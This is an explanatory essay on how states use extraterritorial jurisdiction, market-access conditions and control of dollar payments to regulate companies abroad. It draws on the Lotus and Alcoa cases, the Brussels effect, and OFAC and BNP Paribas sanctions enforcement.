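# Extraterritorial jurisdiction and market access as levers over companies that move abroad

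## What gives a state legal power over a company outside its borders?

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, companies and conduct outside its territory. It matters to companies that work in one country and need customers, banks or suppliers in another. In March 2023, for example, Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco manufacturer registered in Mumbai, agreed to pay $332,500 to the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, over tobacco it had sold to a North Korean customer. The tobacco went from India to North Korea through China, but the customer's intermediaries paid about $369,228 for it in US dollars. According to OFAC (2023), the manufacturer had thereby caused American banks to break the sanctions.

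The company settled, so no court ruled on whether OFAC had the authority it claimed. Judging such a claim starts with identifying the kind of authority involved, because international lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three different powers. The usual definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. As *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) explains them, jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to them, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience, which in practice means arrests, seizures, inspections and closures.

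These powers do not reach equally far. Enforcement remains strictly territorial, according to Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), whereas a state may make rules for events abroad if it has a genuine connection to them. So France may forbid its citizens to bribe officials in Brazil, but French police may not arrest them there, because a police operation would interfere with Brazil's control of its own territory in a way that the French law does not. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council objected to the abduction despite his crimes. To enforce a rule on conduct abroad, a state must therefore get the other state's help, or wait until the offender, or some of the offender's money or goods, enters its own territory.

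Courts can also be an obstacle. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 lets Americans sue anyone who profits from property that Cuba confiscated from them, and Congress plainly meant it to deter foreign companies from doing business there. But American courts will hear a case only against a defendant with "minimum contacts" with the United States. Dodge (2023) points out in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part I)* that courts have found that the foreign companies lacked those contacts, so they cannot apply the law to its intended targets, even though it remains in force.

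Courts and police increasingly order a company that is present in their country, or merely offers services there, to hand over data it stores on servers elsewhere. These orders fall somewhere between making rules and enforcing them, because they obtain evidence from abroad without sending officers there. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, regards their legality as unsettled, since mostly Western states issue them.

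### Six accepted connections

No general treaty says when a state may make rules for conduct abroad. The law is customary, meaning that it grows out of what states do in the belief that the law permits or requires it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional bases:

- Conduct in the territory: US prosecutors charged Frédéric Pierucci, a French executive of the engineering company Alstom, with approving bribes to Indonesian officials from an office in Connecticut.
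- Effects in the territory: in 2014 China blocked an alliance of three European shipping companies because of what it might do to Chinese markets.
- Conduct by nationals: the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American citizens and companies to bribe foreign officials, wherever they do it.
- Harm to nationals: the United States makes it a crime to kill an American abroad.
- Threats to national security: a state may prosecute a foreigner who counterfeits its currency overseas.
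- Universal jurisdiction: any state may punish piracy or torture, with no connection to the offence at all.

States mostly base their jurisdiction over companies on territory, effects and nationality. Outside criminal law, they rarely rely on harm to their nationals. National security is more flexible than the other bases because international law leaves each state largely free to decide what threatens it. Ryngaert reports that most observers think it also covers administrative rules such as trade restrictions. China applied this basis broadly in its 2020 security law for Hong Kong, which covers offences committed outside Hong Kong by people who have never lived there.

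None of the six takes priority over the others. Two or three states can each have a valid claim to regulate the same company for the same act, and customary law has no rule for choosing between them.

### The Lotus and the aluminium cartel

The modern argument over a state's legal power beyond its borders starts with the collision of the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas on 2 August 1926. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

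France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the court sided with Turkey, reasoning that restrictions on independent states "cannot therefore be presumed". It held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission, but has wide discretion within its own territory to apply its law to acts that took place elsewhere. Turkey had arrested Demons in its own port. The court also gave a narrower reason: the deaths happened on a Turkish ship, which was legally equivalent to Turkish territory, so the offence had taken effect in Turkey even though the officer was on a French ship.

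The narrower reason has held up better. States do not act as though everything not forbidden were allowed. According to Ryngaert, they tend to follow a 1935 Harvard research project, which required a state to show a positive ground for its claim and is the source of the list of accepted bases. Of the broad holding, only the ban on acting in another state's territory survives intact.

American courts at first took a stricter position than the *Lotus* court. According to a later American decision, *United States v. Nippon Paper*, the Supreme Court took the view in 1909 that only the law of the place where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful. The Second Circuit departed from that view in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. The foreign defendant was Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company that had taken over foreign properties of the American producer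 Alcoa and had many of the same shareholders. It had joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in a cartel run through a Swiss corporation. Under their 1936 agreement, a producer that exceeded its quota paid the others a royalty, and shipments to the United States counted towards the quota.

The court cleared Alcoa of taking part, because overlapping shareholders did not make the two companies one, but it held Limited liable. Its reasoning, known as the effects doctrine, was that any state may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences at home which the state condemns, even if the wrongdoer owes it no allegiance. The court limited the doctrine to conduct that was intended to affect imports and actually did affect them. Almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America might affect American prices, and the court did not believe Congress meant to punish all of that.

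The second condition was easier for the government to meet than it sounds. Average yearly imports rose under the 1936 agreement from about 15 million pounds to about 33 million, though they fell from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of domestic production. The court drew no conclusion from either figure. It held that once the government had proved intent, the cartel member had to prove that the agreement had not affected imports, which Limited had not done.

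Many places now apply the doctrine, including China, whose Anti-Monopoly Law covers foreign conduct that restricts competition in the Chinese market. The doctrine usually requires a "substantial" effect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, from 1987, also included conduct that was only intended to have such an effect. The corresponding section of the *Restatement (Fourth)*, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reprints, drops the reference to intention.

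### How strong must the connection be?

Lawyers have proposed two tests for the cases between a slight effect within a state's borders, which is too little to give it jurisdiction, and a cartel, which is enough.

The *Restatement (Third)* required even a state with a recognised basis for jurisdiction to hold back if regulating would be unreasonable, which courts were to decide by weighing its interests against those of the other states involved. The idea came from American antitrust judges in the 1970s who worried about the consequences of *Alcoa*. The *Restatement (Fourth)* did not find that states felt bound to weigh interests in this way, so it withdrew the requirement as a rule of international law and kept it only as a way of reading American statutes. Ryngaert, who would have liked the rule to exist, had looked for support and found two decisions, one German and one American. The European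 Court of Justice had declined to take up the idea in 1988. Ryngaert still thinks a duty of restraint can follow from broader principles, such as proportionality and the ban on intervening in other states' affairs, but that is more an argument about what the law should be than a description of what governments do.

The *Restatement (Fourth)* centers on a "genuine connection" between the state and the thing it regulates. This is the better description of state practice, but it is not much help as a test, since nobody has defined it and governments seldom invoke it against each other. It can settle easy cases. For example, a web page that people in Germany can open but that its author never aimed at them is a poor ground for applying German criminal law, and German and English courts do look for some form of targeting. Harder cases, including the tobacco sale, remain unsettled. Transnational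 Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026) contains an argument that merely clearing a dollar payment is not a substantial effect, but OFAC acts on the opposite view.

Because international law is so permissive, the limits that constrain states in practice are mostly domestic. In the United States the main one is the presumption against extraterritoriality, and the leading case on it is the Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). National Australia Bank had bought a mortgage-servicing company in Florida, and in 2001 it wrote down that company's value by a total of $2.2 billion. Australian shareholders who had bought their shares outside the United States sued in New York under the main American ban on securities fraud, claiming that executives in Florida had rigged the valuation models.

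For some forty years, lower courts had handled such suits by asking whether enough of the fraud, or enough of its effects, lay in the United States, and then guessing whether Congress would have wanted the law to apply. The Supreme Court rejected that method. It held that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does, and the securities statute gave no such indication. The connection to Florida was not enough to save the suit. Nearly every cross-border dispute involves some activity in the United States, and the court said the presumption would be a "craven watchdog" if any such activity could defeat it. Judges must instead identify the statute's "focus" and ask where it occurred. Here the focus was the purchase and sale of securities, and the shareholders lost because their purchases had taken place abroad.

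In 2023 the court tightened the test in *Abitron*, a trademark case. It held, five to four, that the conduct relevant to a statute's focus must take place in the United States, so confusion among customers there was not enough.

*Morrison* gives foreign companies only limited protection, because the presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for reading statutes and does not limit Congress. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused to apply the federal ban on job discrimination to an American working abroad, and Congress amended the law that same year to cover American citizens employed overseas. If a company escapes an American statute because of the presumption, Congress can likewise amend the statute to cover it.

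### Three ways to reach a company that has left

For a company that moves, all this comes down to three ways in which a state can still get at it.

A state may regulate its own nationals anywhere. A company usually counts as a national if it is incorporated under the state's law or run from its territory. Some states also regulate foreign subsidiaries that their nationals control, as the United States does in its Cuba sanctions. The European Community protested against American claims to this kind of jurisdiction in 1982, but the United States maintained them.

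A state can claim legal power over a foreign company because the company sells in its market or because the company's conduct has effects there. *Alcoa* is the classic case of jurisdiction based on effects. A state can also act before any harm occurs by imposing a market-access condition, a rule that a firm must satisfy, wherever it is based, to sell in that market. The EU regulates the timber that importers place on its market, and the United States bars goods made with forced labour. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, binds some foreign firms that serve people in Europe. Formally, the state regulates only what comes in, but in substance it changes how people log forests and run factories elsewhere, which is why critics see rich countries imposing their preferences on poor ones. Governments have protested less than one might expect. Ryngaert attributes this partly to the rules' aims, which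 many states share, and partly to exemptions that defer to local rules.

The law can also reach a company through an intermediary it needs, such as a bank, as happened to Godfrey Phillips. The United States had forbidden banks under its authority to provide services for trade with North Korea, and it held the Indian firm liable for causing them to do so. Its case did not rest on the firm's nationality or on protecting American smokers. A state can indisputably give orders to banks on its own soil, but it claims much more power when it holds a foreigner liable for leading such a bank to break them.

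### One company, three moves

Tarn, an invented company, makes accounting software. It is incorporated in Delaware, its managers and programmers work in Boston, and its customers are American, so it is fully subject to American law.

Tarn first re-registers in Singapore and changes nothing else, which gains it very little. Its staff still act on American territory, and many statutes apply to more than companies incorporated in the United States. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, covers companies organised under American law and also those with their principal place of business in the United States. Only a law that depends on incorporation alone would stop applying to Tarn. Even then, the state may have jurisdiction, since Ryngaert finds some support for an anti-evasion ground that covers people who set up an artificial legal vehicle to get round domestic rules, though not honest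 business between foreigners.

Next the managers and programmers move to Singapore as well, which matters for any law that follows the person. Tarn is now a foreign company doing its work abroad, though its American employees remain bound as individuals, and some of the rules would apply again if an American parent controlled it. Tarn still has American customers, so whether American law applies begins to depend on the subject of each statute. If Tarn fixes prices with a rival, American antitrust law applies as it did to the aluminium cartel. If Tarn refuses to promote an American programmer in Singapore because of her religion, the federal discrimination law does not apply, because Congress exempted foreign employers that no American company controls. The American government can still seize the money that American customers owe Tarn.

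Finally, Tarn gives up its American customers and sells only in Europe and Asia. The United States can no longer base a claim to jurisdiction on sales. It could still base one on effects if Tarn's conduct did serious damage in the United States, but it would have nothing within reach to enforce the claim against. Its remaining leverage is over whatever Tarn buys from Americans. If Tarn bills in dollars and rents its servers from an American cloud provider, the United States can order the bank and the provider to drop it, without having to show that Tarn itself is subject to American law. If Tarn bills in euros and rents its servers from a firm with no American ties, the United States loses that leverage too. By then Tarn is subject to other regulators, in Singapore, where it is registered and does its work, and in the European countries where it now sells.

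## When is the threat of losing a market enough to change a company's conduct?

A company that has moved abroad but still sells in its old market has three choices when that market imposes a rule it dislikes. It can comply, it can leave, or it can keep selling, break the rule and hope to get away with it. The model below is an illustration with invented figures. It treats the decision as purely financial and uses five quantities:

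- V is the value of the profit the firm expects from the market in future.
- C is the total cost of complying, including any profit the firm must give up.
- A is the value of the firm's assets that the state can seize.
- F is the fine.
- q is the chance that the state finds the breach and punishes it with both the fine and exclusion from the market.

The firm prefers complying to leaving if C is less than V, and prefers complying to defying if C is less than q × (V + the smaller of F and A). The formula uses the smaller of F and A because a firm that has already lost the market has little reason to pay a fine, so the state collects only what it can seize.

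Suppose V is €3 billion, A is €0.1 billion, F is €2 billion and C is €0.4 billion. Complying is clearly better than leaving. If q is 0.2, defying costs an average of 0.2 × €3.1 billion, or €0.62 billion, which is more than C, so the firm complies. If q is 0.1, defying costs an average of only €0.31 billion, so the firm defies. It switches when q is about 0.13.

Almost all of the pressure comes from exclusion. If the state seized the assets but let the firm keep selling, the expected loss at a q of 0.2 would be €20 million, far too little to make the firm spend €400 million.

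The same calculation shows what a firm gains by moving. Suppose the firm kept €2 billion of property in the state's territory. At a q of 0.1, its expected loss from defying the state was €0.5 billion, so it complied. Once it has moved all but €0.1 billion of that property abroad, the expected loss falls to €0.31 billion, and defying the state becomes less expensive than complying. At a q of 0.2, the move changes nothing, because the threat to the firm's sales is enough by itself to make it comply. In this example, moving helps the firm only if enforcement is already weak.

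Now suppose C is €10 billion, because the rule forbids a profitable activity worldwide. No firm will give up €10 billion to keep a market worth €3 billion. If the firm is certain to be caught breaking the rule, it will leave the market, since defying the rule would cost €3.1 billion and leaving costs €3 billion. If it has a reasonable chance of escaping notice, it does better to keep selling until the state stops it. The state could make compliance worthwhile by acting together with other states that have large markets, which raises V, or by narrowing the rule, which lowers C.

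### One version or two

A firm can often comply more cheaply by selling one product in the regulated market and another everywhere else. Suppose that changing the product worldwide still costs €0.4 billion, while changing it only for the regulated market costs €0.1 billion, plus €0.15 billion to maintain two versions. The firm will sell two versions, and C falls to €0.25 billion. It now complies even at a q of 0.1, but customers elsewhere don't benefit from the rule. If maintaining two versions cost €0.35 billion instead, a single version would be cheaper, and the firm would follow the rule worldwide.

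Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a similar decision tree to AI companies while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They expected splitting to be expensive when a rule requires "early forking", a change to a fundamental feature early in development that forces the company to maintain two systems in parallel. They expected it to be cheap when a rule only requires a notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. They thought companies would probably sell EU-compliant versions of some high-risk products, including medical devices, outside the EU. They did not expect outright bans to spread this way, because a ban leaves no compliant version to sell elsewhere.

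A market's absolute size affects whether a firm stays in it, while its size relative to the firm's other markets affects whether the firm sells only the version of its product that meets that market's rules. A firm that earns a tenth of its profit in Europe may well want to stay there without redesigning all its products to meet European rules.

### Bradford's five conditions

The best-known theory of how one market's rules spread is the Brussels effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term for the way EU rules become global through market forces, without treaties or threats of sanctions. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives five conditions for it.

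**Market size** corresponds to V, but only business that a firm could not replace elsewhere counts. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which had a strong presence in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars there.

**Regulatory capacity** is the expertise and resources to write and enforce rules, along with the authority to shut out firms that do not comply. It largely determines q. Bradford uses it to explain why fast-growing economies with large markets do not automatically become global regulators.

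Strict standards matter because a firm that meets the strictest rule will often meet the laxer ones too. A country that prefers lenient rules therefore cannot displace a European standard without adopting an even stricter one.

**Inelastic targets** are things that do not move away when a state regulates them. European consumers stay in Europe, so a cosmetics company cannot escape a rule about the products they buy by moving its factory. Capital is much more mobile, and a European tax on financial transactions could send the trading to other financial centres. This condition matters most when a company relocates, because moving its headquarters lets it easily avoid rules that depend on where they are, but does not move its customers.

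**Non-divisibility** means that a firm cannot keep different standards for different markets, or finds it too expensive. The reason may be economic, as when Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it was sold. It may also be legal. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, although the American authorities had cleared it. The companies could not merge in one part of the world and stay separate in another.

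Some standards are difficult, but not impossible, to follow for one market alone. American farmers could in principle grow genetically modified crops for the home market and other crops for Europe, but they would need separate fields, equipment and storage, and some have chosen to grow only varieties that the EU has approved. Other standards, such as those for wages, are easy to limit to one market, because a company that pays European wages in Europe does not have to pay them anywhere else.

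### Legal reach and voluntary adoption

Bradford's first four conditions explain why a foreign firm obeys European rules when it sells in Europe, but only non-divisibility explains why it would follow them elsewhere. People often use "the Brussels effect" for both, though they give a state different kinds of power. If an American website offers services to Germans, the GDPR legally binds it in how it handles their data, but the site can choose whether to give Texans the same rights.

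Schrepel (2026), in *Where EU digital law stops*, measured legal reach separately by reviewing the scope provisions of 34 EU digital laws. Twenty of the laws cover firms with no establishment in the EU, though none of the five adopted between 2000 and 2015 do. Twelve also require foreign firms to keep a representative in the EU, and under the product liability directive that representative is liable for the foreign manufacturer's defective products. In the model, a liable representative raises A because the authorities can collect from somebody within their reach. The EU's law on the digital resilience of finance restricts customers instead, by forbidding European financial firms to use a foreign technology provider classed as critical if the provider refuses to incorporate in the EU.

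Voluntary adoption is less secure because a firm can reverse it. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Airbnb's American privacy policy allowed users to ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019 Airbnb changed the policy to allow this only "in certain jurisdictions".

### Do firms really adopt the strict rule everywhere?

The Airbnb example comes from Frankenreiter (2022), *Cost-Based California Effects*, the main empirical challenge to Bradford. The usual evidence for the Brussels effect in privacy was that Google and Facebook had rewritten their policies for users everywhere. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late 2017 to October 2019 and checked a sample by hand against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, only 10 of the 150 American sites in the sample (6.7 per cent) met more than half of the requirements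 for American users, while 52 (34.7 per cent) did so for European users. Amazon, for example, had changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. Google and Facebook were therefore unusual, and Frankenreiter concludes that online services can often afford to treat customers in different places differently, even though privacy was supposed to be one of the areas where they could not.

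The best evidence on the other side comes from Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024). *Filling the Void* found that 75 per cent of the firms in its sample used the same privacy policy for European and American users. The sample was 177 firms, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*. Part of the disagreement with Frankenreiter may come from what each study counted, since a single text can still give people unequal rights. Pinterest, for example, showed American users a policy that listed the GDPR's rights but reserved them for Europeans. Davis also said that the spillover did not amount to perfect compliance in the United States. Frankenreiter's measure seems better for this question because it is based on what the policy promised to whom.

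Privacy policies are only promises, and Frankenreiter admits that they may not reflect real changes in how websites behave. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy*, instead loaded the same 525 popular sites from ten countries and counted the connections to tracking companies. The sites made 50.5 per cent fewer connections when visited from EU countries, so many of them clearly treat European visitors differently. But 28 per cent showed cookie banners in all ten countries. The study calls this a "moderate Brussels effect" and describes EU law as mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe much more than others.

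Researchers also disagree about why some firms do adopt the strict rule everywhere. Bradford's main explanation is the cost of keeping two standards. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that firms were more likely to extend the cheaper protections to Americans, so cost has some influence. But the strongest predictor was whether the firm had a physical presence in the EU, and their results did not support fear of punishment as an explanation. They suggest that lawyers and compliance staff in European offices may persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. If they are right, a regulator will find it harder to influence firms that leave, because a firm that closes its European office loses the people who were arguing for European standards.

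### Politics, reputation and arrest

Foreign governments now seem less like the passive spectators Bradford described in 2014, who could do little about the EU's rules. In late July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The next day President Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU, as World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* recounts. The model doesn't account for this kind of pressure because it treats q as a fact about the regulator. But q may be low even if the regulator finds every breach, because it also depends on whether politicians are willing to accept the consequences of punishing a company. Excluding a popular company, for example, would also annoy the voters who use it.

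The usual reply is that Europe has leverage of its own. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* points out that American technology companies still need European customers, and that the EU can use its "anti-coercion instrument" to retaliate against economic pressure. This is a fair point about V, but it does not settle whether the EU will use its power.

The EU may also decide to regulate less. In July 2026, an amendment to the AI Act took effect six days before the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, it postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay fits Bradford's long-held view that the strongest check on the EU's power would come from inside it. But a real chance of delay gives companies a reason to wait before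 spending money on compliance.

Reputation can push a firm towards complying even when the sums favour defiance. A firm that publicly breaks the rules in one market may lose customers in others, and V does not include this loss. Complying can also bring in business if buyers outside Europe take it as a sign that a product is trustworthy. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this might happen with AI used in legal work or to identify people from their faces. The value of a good reputation will vary a great deal between firms. A bank or a hospital supplier probably has more to lose from being known for breaking the law than a firm whose customers never hear about it.

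Finally, the model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the decision is up to managers, who have their own interests. In the example where q is 0.1, defiance saves the firm an average of €90 million, most of which goes to shareholders. A director who might go to prison for defying the law could reasonably refuse. The United States charged Frédéric Pierucci, the Alstom executive, personally over the Indonesian bribes. This kind of pressure works even on a company with no assets in the country, but only if the law makes the breach a crime and the manager is willing to travel to that country, or to another that would extradite.

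## How does control of dollar payments let the United States punish foreign firms?

When two foreign companies pay each other in dollars, the money usually passes through banks in the United States. This gives the American government power over companies that have no American customers, staff or property. OFAC's case against Godfrey Phillips India depended entirely on such payments.

### One payment, step by step

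Suppose a tea exporter in Mombasa sells tea to a wholesaler in Karachi. Neither company does any business in the United States, but they agree on a price of 500,000 US dollars.

1. The wholesaler tells its bank in Karachi to pay, and the bank takes $500,000 off the wholesaler's dollar balance.
2. The Karachi bank keeps its own dollars in a correspondent account, which is an account that one bank holds at another, at Bank A in New York. It instructs Bank A to pay the exporter's bank. The instruction usually travels over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks but holds no money.
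3. Bank A's software searches the message for the names of sanctioned people, companies and countries, and stops the payment if it finds one.
4. Bank A takes $500,000 out of the Karachi bank's account and pays it to Bank B, the New York bank where the Mombasa bank has its own correspondent account. The money moves through one of two American clearing systems, either Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, which belongs to private banks. According to PYMNTS, CHIPS was clearing about $1.6 trillion a day around 2014.
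5. Bank B adds $500,000 to the Mombasa bank's account, and the Mombasa bank credits the exporter.

American law governs Banks A and B because they are in New York, while the wholesaler, the exporter and their own banks act entirely in Pakistan and Kenya. If the tea had gone to a buyer under American sanctions, Banks A and B would have broken the sanctions by handling the payment, even if they knew nothing about the buyer. The American government claims that the foreign companies would then have broken American law too, by causing the banks to break the sanctions.

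A dollar payment can avoid New York if the exporter and the wholesaler use the same bank, which can move the dollars from one to the other on its own books. But any bank that regularly offers dollar payments needs an account at an American bank, or at a foreign bank that has one. *Dollar and the United States' Exorbitant Power to Sanction* describes this access as a matter of "life or death" for a bank. Even if a company like the tea exporter can do without access to America, its bank probably needs the account, so the bank will refuse business that might put it at risk.

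### Causing an American bank to break the law

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The act makes it a crime to wilfully break the sanctions or "cause a violation" of them. A foreign company can therefore be guilty even if the ban applies only to the American bank. OFAC can also impose civil penalties without proving that the company acted wilfully.

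The sanctions on Iran, for example, forbid anyone to export services to Iran from the United States. Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader whom American prosecutors charged with moving money for Iran, argued that this ban did not cover him because he was not American, he had done nothing in the United States, and a bank that clears a payment does not "export" anything. In October 2016 Judge Richard Berman, of the federal court in Manhattan, rejected these arguments. According to Orrick's *The World in US Courts* (2016), he ruled that clearing counted as an export of services and that the use of New York banks provided any American connection the law required. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion To Dismiss Indictment* (2016) remarks that courts rarely interpret the scope of sanctions crimes, and one reason is that most companies settle.

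The American government can also create or remove this liability by changing its rules. Until November 2008, it let American banks clear Iran-related payments between non-Iranian foreign banks. Lawyers called these payments "U-turns" because the money came into the United States and went straight out again. When the exemption ended, these payments became an offence, although their connection to the United States had not changed.

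### BNP Paribas

The largest of these cases ended in 2014, when BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to break American sanctions. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014), the bank admitted to moving at least $8.8336 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned clients between 2004 and 2012. The department's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions* attributes about $6.4 billion of this to Sudan, $1.7 billion to Cuba and more than $650 million to Iran.

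The bank's subsidiary in Geneva did most of the Sudanese business. In 1997, shortly after the United States imposed its sanctions, it became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese state-owned bank. By 2006 it managed the letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay a seller) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90 per cent of these letters were in dollars, so the payments had to get past the filters at American banks.

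BNP's staff got the payments through mainly by leaving out names. Until 2004, the bank's written policy barred them from mentioning Sudanese entities in messages to American banks, and employees stamped some payment orders "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO". They also used "cover payments", in which one bank sends the full details directly to the recipient's bank and gives the American banks only an instruction to move money between banks.

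Another method relied on "satellite banks", which were neither Sudanese nor American. A Sudanese bank that wanted to pay someone in dollars first moved the money to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Geneva, a transfer that no American bank saw. The satellite bank then sent the money through New York in its own name, so the American bank saw no sign that the customer was Sudanese. A senior compliance officer warned colleagues in August 2005 that BNP was circumventing the embargo, but the business continued until 2007.

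BNP forfeited the whole $8.8336 billion and paid a fine of $140 million, for a total of $8.97 billion. The plea agreement set the fine at twice the bank's gain from the offence, so the gain was about $70 million and the total penalty was some 128 times as large. Going by these figures alone, a chance of punishment of less than 1 per cent would have been enough to make the business unprofitable on average. Nobody at the bank could have known in 2004 that prosecutors would demand the full value of the payments instead of the profit, and the $70 million may not include what the bank hoped to earn from the same clients later. Still, the penalty gave every other international bank a reason to reassess the risk of such business.

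A bank will pay $8.9bn only if refusing would cost it more. PYMNTS reported before the settlement that the negotiations were mainly about whether BNP would lose its right to clear dollars. BNP lost part of that right when it accepted a one-year suspension from 1 January 2015, mainly for its oil, gas and commodity finance business in certain locations (BNP Paribas, 2014). These offices sent their dollar payments through another bank for the year. Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* adds that BNP could not clear dollars for unaffiliated banks in New York and London for two years. The American authorities used only a small part of their power to exclude BNP, which kept its American licences and expected to go on serving the vast majority of its clients as before.

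They also gained lasting influence over how BNP operates. The bank agreed to route all of the group's dollar payments through its New York branch and set up a compliance office in New York. According to the Federal Reserve (2014), that office could audit any transaction by any BNP office in the world for breaches of American sanctions. The Federal Reserve issued its order jointly with the French banking regulator, which could also enforce it. The French regulator's involvement solved the problem that American inspectors have no right to compel anything in Paris or Geneva.

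### A second bill for the same business

BNP has since lost a jury verdict in a private lawsuit over its payments for Sudan, *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*. In October 2025, a federal jury in New York awarded nearly $21 million to three Sudanese refugees who accused the bank of helping to finance the government that abused them. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Asks Appeals Court to Toss Sudan Abuse Verdict* (2026) describes the case as the first trial among thousands of refugees' claims. The awards average about $7 million each, so a thousand more like them would cost BNP nearly as much as the 2014 penalty.

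Because most of the transactions went through Geneva, the judge decided that Swiss law governed the claims, and the jury found the bank liable under Swiss rules on accomplices rather than under sanctions law. In *BNP Paribas Case Could Upend Global Banking Norms*, Polkes, Matsuoka and Gordon (2026) object that the court had dismissed every American defendant by then, and that Switzerland had told the court the bank's conduct was legal there. They are lawyers at White & Case and write from the banks' side, but both facts count against the verdict. If the verdict stands, a bank can face an American jury over services that were lawful in the country where it provided them.

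The appeal is before the Second Circuit. BNP Paribas argues in *Sudan Litigation* (2025, updated August 2026) that it financed only ordinary trade in goods such as oil, cotton and grain, and that this did not cause the plaintiffs' injuries. The Swiss and American governments filed briefs supporting the bank in May 2026. ECCHR (2026), a human rights organisation, and other groups filed one supporting the refugees. The American government punished BNP in 2014 but is now trying to protect it from a lawsuit over some of the same business, which shows that private plaintiffs can use American courts in ways the government does not want.

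### How much enforcement depends on the dollar

BNP had a large branch in New York, which handled some of the forbidden payments itself. Many of the companies OFAC has penalised since then had no such presence. The theory in these cases is that a foreign deal comes under American law because its dollar payment passed through American banks. Lawyers call this currency-based jurisdiction, or correspondent account jurisdiction.

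Until recently nobody had measured how often OFAC used it. Abely and Anderson (2026) went through all 127 enforcement actions that OFAC made public between 20 January 2017 and 20 January 2025, a period that covers the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. The penalties and settlements came to $3.16 billion. Abely and Anderson recorded which connections to the United States OFAC had described in each case, with these results:

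| Connection to the United States | Actions | Share of actions | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar payment only | 18 | 14% | 39% |
| Dollar payment and, in most cases, another connection | 8 | 6% | 21% |
| Other connections only | 101 | 80% | 40% |

The cases in the bottom row are the familiar type, such as Amazon's sales to customers in Iran and Syria, or the German company SAP's software exports from the United States to Iran. The 18 in the top row include banks such as Société Générale, but also an Australian logistics company, a Thai plastics trader and an Italian animation studio. These last three do not clear dollars themselves and were bank customers who received payments in dollars.

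Currency-based cases brought in an average of about $73 million each, and the others about $12.5 million. The gap would be far wider without Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange with American customers, which paid $969 million. A few banks account for much of the currency-based total. Standard Chartered alone paid roughly $650 million, about a third of it, and that bank had other American connections. The 60 per cent figure therefore shows how important the theory has been in OFAC's biggest cases, but it doesn't mean that OFAC would have collected nothing without it.

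Abely and Anderson also found that currency-based cases made up almost 90 per cent of the reported value of forbidden transactions. They warn against relying on this number, because OFAC had not published the value in 20 cases, none of them currency-based.

OFAC may have stopped bringing cases that rest on a dollar payment alone, at least for now. All 15 of its enforcement actions in President Trump's second term up to 15 May 2026 involved an American person or company, or conduct on American territory. This is suggestive, but if purely dollar-based cases had continued at their earlier rate of 14 per cent, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of finding none among 15. OFAC has not given up the legal theory behind these cases, so a bank would be unwise to assume that it can now process such payments safely.

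Fines also understate the effect of currency-based jurisdiction, because a bank that fears one will restrict what its customers do. Some banks withdraw from a sanctioned region altogether and stop handling even the business that the sanctions allow, so their customers cannot get paid for it. A penalty on one bank can therefore change the conduct of thousands of companies unknown to OFAC.

### Is it lawful?

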